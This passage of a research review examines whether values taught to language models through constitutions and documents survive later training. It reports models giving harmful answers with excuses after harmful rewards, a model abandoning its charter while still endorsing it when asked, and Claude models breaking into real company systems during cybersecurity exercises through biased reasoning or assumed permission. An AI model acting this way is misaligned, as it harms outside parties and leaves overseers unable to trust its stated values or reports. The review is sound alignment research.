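The team had trained three versions of the model, whose constitutions differed mainly in the reason they gave for following the rules. One gave no reason, and another stated that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the rule to favour America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. When asked about their choices, the models trained on the second and third constitutions gave the corresponding reasons. After being rewarded for harmful answers, however, all three versions gave harmful answers and made excuses at about the same rates.

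In earlier work, Kutasov and colleagues got much better behaviour from transcripts in which the assistant explained its values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also notes an earlier finding by Li and colleagues that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

The two studies may have reached different results partly because they used different models. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude models, while the later study used one 20-billion-parameter model and trained it only once on each constitution, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

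The assistant in Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts also reasoned about the specific case, whereas national interest is a much more remote reason not to help with card fraud. The preference for America behind that reason often weakened during later reinforcement learning, whether or not the rewards opposed the constitution. All three versions had also finished their character training with rewards for following the rules, which may have reduced differences from the earlier stages.

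The difference in tests probably matters most. The earlier studies tested models in unfamiliar situations, where a stated reason can help a model choose between several rules that fit its training examples equally well. But once a developer rewards harmful answers, the examples favour breaking the rule against harm. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

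It is also unclear how much of the benefit of giving a reason comes from its content. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then gave it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}". But a sentence unrelated to boxes, stating only that the question was one of a larger set, raised the rate to 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain this result, but it suggests that comparisons of training with and without reasons should include irrelevant text as a control.

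### Supportive, neutral and opposed training

Whether a model keeps a principle it was taught depends on its later training. Kutasov and colleagues took copies of a small Claude model, some of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. The documents' benefits lasted through this training, and the two kinds of training worked better together than either did alone. This is good evidence that document training can form part of a larger programme. But the rewards supported the documents, so the experiment could not show which would prevail if they conflicted.

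Training that neither rewards nor penalises a taught behaviour can still weaken it. In OpenAI's experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, the effects of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI tended to disappear during training on mathematics and code.

De la Fuente and Conmy found similar erosion in two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues. Both versions had learned from demonstrations to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less likely to harm people or to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being replaced. One had first trained on documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both further on ordinary instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point, the version that had trained on the documents had lost 39% of its improvement, and the other had lost 88%. They ran this only once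 for each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Training on Qwen's ordinary answers after the demonstrations restored general ability the model had lost, but made it behave worse. Mixing the two from the start let the model keep most of its ability and its good behaviour. So a taught principle can fade simply because the model stops practising it.

Training that contradicted the written principles was much more destructive in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that allocates work fairly and never mentions cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where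 the charter required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The team next replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, then repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A developer who tested it only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

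The strict Bayesian version of the persona selection account helps explain why so few examples were enough. A fair dispatcher and a profit-seeking one are equally likely to make the 8,028 ambiguous assignments, so only the 164 conflicting assignments change the odds between the two. Even if a profit-seeking dispatcher were only 10% more likely to make each of these, together they would multiply the odds in its favor by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. The account explains the conversations less well, because a model that had simply become a profit-seeking character would be unlikely to keep endorsing the charter.

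Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on assignments that depended on only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses but didn't show anyone following them.

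The effect of document training depended on the method of later training, even without any conflicting examples. Document training made another Gemma model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter after ambiguous demonstrations, but the advantage was only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. When the team let the model reason first, its reasoning sometimes quoted phrases from the charter, but it still chose the cheapest crew. The team could not tell whether the model no longer retained some of the rules or retained them without applying them. Most of these experiments used a single invented setting, usually with one run per condition, and Anthropic's unpublished methods may work better.

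Some taught values have held up better. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness persisted under adversarial pressure. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon*, their models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing. Values practised through rewards may last longer than values learned from documents. But the character-trained gpt-oss-20b had also practised its rules through rewards, and they did not last.

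### Misjudging the facts

A model can accept a rule and interpret it correctly but still break it by misjudging the facts. For example, a model that is not supposed to attack real companies may attack one because it concludes that the company is fictional. Something like this seems to have happened in four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

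In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic regarded them mainly as operational failures in which Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this explanation in a longer assessment in September, concluding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

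The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote during one incident that it was in a simulation, although it was able to recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the record, and the copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

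Anthropic then edited the record and had the model continue from various points. When the model resumed just before committing to a harmful plan, it noted that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in 88% when the signs that it was real were stronger. It went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

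A simple mistake about the facts cannot fully explain this, since changing what the model wrote about the facts did not change what it did. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Mythos 5 thus resembles the character-trained models that argued their way around the rule against harm, though it argued about the facts instead of the rule. Its recent actions also affected its behavior. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

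Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to access the company's system, because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model went on to access the system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Correcting this model's mistaken belief about permission was mostly enough to make it follow the principle again.

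It is unclear whether rewards caused the biased reasoning. Anthropic found milder examples of it in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but these did not become more common during training. This is some evidence that the rewards were not directly reinforcing it. Many training environments are simulations, so the models may also have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

More practice in accepting limits seemed to reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic left some environments out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now considers a mistake. In these environments, a task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns reward only by accepting this. Anthropic took a mid-training copy of the model and trained it with a broader set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the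 released Mythos 5 about 4.1.
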